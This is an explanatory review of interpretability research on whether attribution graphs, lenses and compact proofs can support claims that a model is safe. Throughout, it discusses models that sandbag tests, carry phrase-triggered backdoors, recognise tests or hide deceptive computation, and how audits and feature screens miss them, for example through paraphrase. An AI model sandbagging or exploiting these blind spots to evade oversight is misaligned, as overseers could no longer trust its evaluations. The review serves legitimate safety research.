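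The same work led to a new training method, in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the training had never directly rewarded that behaviour. Ablating the representations the training had added, such as those for "honest" and "integrity", largely reversed the improvement. This showed that the representations helped cause the improvement, which a list of words alone could not establish.

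The lens has known limitations. It has one direction for each token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express, though there are extensions for phrases. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are noisy, and those from the last layers mostly show the next word. Most of the model's features also lie outside the space that the lens describes, and the model can still produce fluent text when researchers suppress that space. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the lens will be useful, for instance for suggesting hypotheses during audits, but limited.

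Anthropic developed a revision called the J++ lens to deal with noisy slopes. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also calculates the slopes differently and filters out spurious words. It still produces one matrix per layer, so it is as easy to use as the original.

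In Anthropic's tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Such tests are important because a procedure that discards poor readings could make the lens's output easier to read without making it more accurate.

### Predicting mistakes from the shape of a graph

Two studies from May 2026 use attribution graphs as warning signals without needing a person to read them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, often wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. It builds graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B on each of three question sets, combining all the features at each token position into one node.

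They then measured the shape of each graph, including its longest path, how concentrated its influence was and how many connections it had:

density = edges / (nodes × (nodes − 1))

average degree = 2 × edges / nodes

On average, graphs of right answers had longer paths, more connections and less concentrated influence. They also had more activity in the middle layers, while graphs of wrong answers relied more on early layers. Qwen3 8B gave similar results. The evidence is less varied than the number of measures suggests, though, because density and average degree differ only in scale for graphs of the same size. For example, a graph with 10 nodes and 18 edges has a density of 0.2 and an average degree of 3.6.

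Guo and colleagues interpret the short paths as superficial matching between the question and the text. Based on this interpretation, they strengthened the question's influence while the model was answering, which corrected some errors. This result is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't confirm the whole interpretation. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, even though this task depends heavily on which passage the model attends to.

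Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect when a model's written reasoning doesn't match its computation. Drawing full graphs for a long chain of thought would be too expensive, so their method works sentence by sentence:

1. It drops tokens that the model was almost certain to write.
2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change.
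3. It keeps the tokens that matter most and draws a small attribution graph around them.
4. A neural network compresses each graph into a vector, and the vectors form an "internal" map of how the sentences relate to one another.
5. The method builds a second map from the model's average activations on each sentence, which stand for the written reasoning.

The final score is the distance between the two maps, or roughly how much one would have to change to match the other. The method did better than earlier detectors on four sets of labelled examples, but the labels come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, not from knowledge of the model's actual computation. The second map also comes from activations, so the method compares two kinds of internal evidence more than it compares the computation with the text.

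An attribution graph can be a good warning signal even if it describes the computation wrongly. Path length depends partly on the type of transcoder, so a long path doesn't prove that the model reasoned in many steps. But if graphs built with the same transcoder consistently have shorter paths for wrong answers than for right ones, path length still helps to predict errors.

Such a signal is less useful when errors are rare. Suppose short paths appear in 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In a balanced set like that of Guo and colleagues, 80% of the flagged answers would be wrong. But if a model in use makes mistakes on only 10% of questions, the detector would flag 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones out of every 1,000, so fewer than a third of the flagged answers would be wrong.

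The association could also fail without warning. If a transcoder has learned datapoint features for texts that recur in its training data, its graphs for those texts will have short paths regardless of how the model processes them. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test with a different transcoder and new kinds of questions. They should also compare the detector with a linear probe on the same activations, since a probe takes far less compute than a graph.

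## What must be shown before an explanation can support a claim that a model is safe?

A warning signal can be useful without explaining anything, but a developer who claims that a model is safe because of what researchers found inside it needs much more evidence. How much depends on the exact claim. For example, a model may sandbag, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test so that people underestimate it. The table lists four claims about sandbagging, from easiest to hardest to support.

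| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A "this is a test" feature lowered the score on this question. | Changing the feature in the original model changes the answer, and changing comparable features doesn't. |
| When the model sandbags, it generally does so through this feature. | The result holds for new questions, wordings and subjects, and researchers can predict when the model will sandbag. |
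| The model has no mechanism for sandbagging. | Researchers can account for everything in the model that could produce it, on every input that could trigger it. |
| It will have none after more training or in new conditions. | Researchers repeat the check for each new version and setting, or know how training changes mechanisms. |

Sharkey and colleagues separate the field's goals in a similar way, by how much of the network researchers must understand, over how wide a range of tasks, and whether they must also follow changes during training.

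### From one answer to a general mechanism

Researchers can already support claims of the first kind with steering and ablation, though self-repair makes a negative result harder to interpret than a positive one.

A claim about a general mechanism needs evidence from many prompts, and averages can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which results varied so much within a task that a circuit could match the model well on average but badly on individual prompts.

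Rewording a model's input can change which features are most active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing, using small open models from five families. They measured overlap as the number of features shared by the two sets divided by the number that appeared in at least one set. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 0.27 for SAE features, which means eight or nine of the 20 stayed the same. For GPT-2's transcoders the overlap was 0.70, or 16 to 17 features.

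In one example, the original sentence activated features for "culture" in the sense of growing a pathogen, and the paraphrase activated features for workplace culture. Someone screening requests by their features would have blocked the original and allowed the paraphrase. Errors in the SAEs and transcoders may not account for all of the difference. The model's own prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, so some features probably changed because the model's computation changed. Either way, a mechanism confirmed for one wording may not operate for another.

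Imprecise explanations do less harm when researchers use them only to flag possible problems. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a crude method might flag both features that detect deception in a text and mechanisms that make the model deceive. An auditor can tell these apart afterwards. Imprecision is a bigger problem when the method flags nothing and someone wants to conclude that the model has no deceptive mechanisms.

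### Three hundred clean graphs

One confirmed case is enough to show that a harmful mechanism exists, but clean cases can only limit how often it operates. Suppose a mechanism is active on a share p of prompts, and researchers draw n prompts independently from the same kind of use. The chance that they miss it every time is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A mechanism active on a fraction p of prompts would be absent from all n graphs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n. With 300 clean graphs, the bound is about 1%. A mechanism active on exactly 1% of prompts would be absent from all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049.

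A 1% bound is a weak guarantee for a widely used model. If people send it a million prompts a day, the mechanism could still be active on 10,000 of them. To lower the bound to one prompt in a million, researchers would need about three million clean graphs.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. At three hours per graph, one person would need 900 hours, or about half a working year, to study 300 graphs, and about 5,000 working years to study three million.

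The formula also assumes that the reader always notices the mechanism when it is active. If the reader would notice it in only a share s of the graphs where it is active, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If s were also a quarter, 300 clean graphs would bound the rate at 4% instead of 1%. If the mechanism were always inside error nodes, s would be zero and no number of graphs would give a bound.

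The choice of prompts matters just as much, because the bound applies only to prompts like those in the sample. It doesn't cover cases where someone chooses prompts to cause harm, or where the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. For example, a model may have a backdoor, meaning a harmful behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. A random sample might never include that phrase, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time.

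### Automation makes the sample larger

Language models can now do much of the slow work of grouping features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features in a graph and had it sort them into supernodes. These were as interpretable as groups made by people, by automated measures. On two-step questions about capitals, the method recovered a group for the intermediate step on 97 of 100 prompts. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically and had another model flag those a person should review.

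A thousand clean graphs would lower the bound to 0.3% if the automatic reader missed nothing. But the 97% comes from a simple task in which the researchers knew what the missing step should be. Nobody has measured how often such a system would overlook a harmful mechanism that it had not been given a description of. Two of the automatic labels that Arora and colleagues generated were also misleading. So far, there is much clearer evidence that automation has increased n than that it has increased s.

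Researchers could measure s by planting mechanisms in models and checking how many the system finds. If it found all of 300 independently planted mechanisms, the same formula would put its miss rate below about 1%, but only for mechanisms like the planted ones.

### The obstacles of January 2025

When Sharkey and colleagues published their review, researchers usually had no known mechanism to check an explanation against. This weakens even claims about a single answer. The review recommended testing explanations on networks whose weights researchers had written by hand or compiled from a simple program. Researchers have since used toy models to expose datapoint features and skipped steps. Tests on language models are less complete. In an auditing game, investigators can check whether they found the planted behaviour, but not whether they explained it correctly, because its mechanism came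 from training.

Incomplete coverage is the main obstacle to claiming that something is absent from a model. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, those features covered at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet. Newer transcoders still miss part of a model's computation, as the error nodes in the Qwen3-8B-Base graphs show.

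The difficulty of scaling these methods limits general claims as well as claims of absence. The review criticised "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers choose tasks because they are easy to study, making the methods look more capable than they are. It also noted that most methods explain one prediction at a time, whereas many dangerous capabilities take a sequence of steps. Researchers can now trace larger models, but explaining every token of a 500-token reply would still take 500 attribution graphs.

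Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation, so it is hard to say when any of these claims has passed its test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a simplified model that helps people predict and control the network, over the search for the one true algorithm. It asks researchers to state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. For sandbagging, one question might be how many points the model would gain on a given test with the "this is a test" feature switched off.

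This proposal would make failures easier to see, though it doesn't settle the philosophical disagreement. It would also expose claims that the measurements don't support, such as a claim that a mechanism is absent based on how often graphs look clean.

### Assuming the worst about whatever is unexplained

The strictest standard for an explanation is a compact proof, which guarantees a minimum level of performance and takes much less computation than running the model on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this standard with very small transformers. Researchers use their explanation of the model to reduce the computation needed for the proof. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee gets weaker.

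Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. In a list that contains 10 and 12, for instance, the 12 gets almost 12 times as much attention as the 10.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers compared several ways of proving a model's accuracy, and averaged the results over the 151 models:

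| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first method gives the best guarantee without any understanding of the model, so a good guarantee alone doesn't show that an explanation is good. The explanation has to give a good guarantee with little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends grading explanations with compact proofs, which reward both accuracy and simplicity.

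The guarantee weakens because researchers must assume that every unexplained part takes whatever value would do the most damage. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.2 logits, and three unexplained components can each change that lead by up to 0.5. On real inputs their effects may mostly cancel, and setting them to their averages might do no harm. But without knowing how they interact, a researcher has to allow for a loss of 1.5, which is enough to change the answer. In a deep model, small errors could add up until the guarantee is worthless, and Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a key challenge.

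Attribution graphs are much more lenient, because error terms fill the same gap. In a compact proof, every unexplained part counts against the result.

Even a perfect proof covers only a property that can be defined precisely. For example, "outputs the largest number" is easy to define for every input, but "never deliberately does badly on a test" would need a definition of "deliberately" that a computer could apply to activations, and none exists.

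### Larger models, narrower guarantees

Researchers have since proved guarantees about much larger networks, mostly by covering only a small region around each chosen input instead of every possible input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in image models. They fed the same input to the whole model and to the circuit, and used verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other throughout the region. They also covered every value that the parts outside the circuit could take in that region, so they didn't have to choose between replacing those values with zeros or with averages.

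Hadad and colleagues show why it is hard to prove that every part of a circuit is necessary. In one toy circuit, three parts compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the circuit outputs their XOR, which equals x₂ because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing only one copy makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves it correct. A researcher who tested one part at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were necessary.

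*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to attention in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had already identified two heads that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. In the smallest region tested, Zhang and colleagues proved that one head's main target stayed the same on all 60 sentences. They could prove this for the other head on only one sentence, although it had attended as expected on 36 of the unchanged sentences. Two heads with the same label can therefore have very different evidence behind them. The second head may still be stable where the proof failed, because the calculated limits can be too cautious.

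These regions are too small for the guarantee to cover replacing a single word. In the paper's calibration, regions two to four times as wide as the smallest one reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. Beyond the first layer, the results also depend partly on error estimates from samples, with a safety margin added, so they are weaker than a proof from the weights alone.

The work closest to attribution graphs is by Ladner and Althoff, who tested SAEs and per-layer transcoders. For a transcoder, they looked for the smallest δ such that

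the largest entry of |MLP(x) − TC(x)| ≤ δ

for every x in a region meant to include paraphrases of a sentence. They found large gaps throughout GPT-2, and the gaps grew in later layers. Retraining one SAE with the verifier's limits as part of its training goal reduced the proven gap by about 90%. Yet they could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest throughout the region.

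Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately. To cover a whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one block falls within the region they checked for the next. For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6, the region they could handle was about five times too small. They used AI tools to help write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so writing proofs may become less of an obstacle. They also warn that a faithful SAE or transcoder may still be incomplete, with no feature for something unsafe. A small δ would limit how much of the layer's output such an omission could affect, but even that small part might matter for safety.

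### After the next update

Showing that a model contains no harmful mechanism does not show that the next version will also lack one. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes and can hide an ability that simple interventions bring back, so a mechanism that seems absent may only be inactive. Other work they cite suggests that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits, so an auditor might find a harmful mechanism while it is still too weak to be dangerous. But a claim that future versions will lack harmful mechanisms would depend on knowing how mechanisms change during training, and few methods can describe this.

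Compact proofs partly solve the problem of model updates. Gross and colleagues' argument holds for any weights in a model of the same design, so a developer only has to repeat the calculation after an update. If the new model had learned a different mechanism, the guarantee would probably weaken, so the developer would at least have a warning.

Changes in how people use a model are harder to cover. A developer may give it new tools, a long-term memory or other agents to work with, without changing its weights. Sharkey and colleagues note that proofs about such a system would need a model of its environment, which may be too complex to formalise.

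### How much understanding is enough?

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that it would become something like an MRI scan for advanced AI within five to ten years. His main argument is that a deceptive model can control what it says, so asking it whether it is deceptive is not a reliable test.

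Reliable detection is a more modest goal than proving absence, and it could still be very useful. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. A scan finds 90% of such problems and gives a false alarm for 5% of sound models. After a clean scan, the chance of a problem falls to

0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

If the scan found only half of such problems, the chance would fall to about 12%. Either result would matter even if nobody understood the whole model, but researchers would need to know how often the scan detects problems that arise naturally. The automated audits described earlier give little reason to assume a rate near 90%. Amodei's argument is a good reason to look inside models, but it doesn't show that the findings will be reliable.

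Neel Nanda, who had once accepted the argument, made that objection in May 2025. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people. Researchers miss things, have no ground truth to check against, and can't say whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. A capable model might also learn to hide its computation from their tools. He would use interpretability as one imperfect layer among several, with probes that need little compute triggering checks that need more.

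An extra safety check helps only if it catches problems the others miss. Two checks that each miss 20% of problems will both miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same problems. Nanda's case is strongest where checking a model's internals reveals something that reading its text would not, as when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. His pessimism about high reliability is a forecast, and he admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

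The argument for complete reverse-engineering is that layers and samples can't rule out a trigger nobody has thought of. Sharkey and colleagues describe the goal, which they trace to Olah, of showing that no mechanism in a model would make it deliberately misbehave. A weaker version, called enumerative safety, would list all of a model's components and check that none relates to, say, biological weapons. If the list were complete, even basic descriptions of the components might be enough.

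This argument is right about the limits of sampling, but it assumes that a dangerous ability has a recognisable component of its own. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that abilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms. A model could combine ordinary knowledge of microbiology, purchasing and laboratory equipment into a dangerous plan without having any feature that anyone would label "biological weapons". A complete list of components would not rule this out, because researchers would also have to understand what the components can do together.
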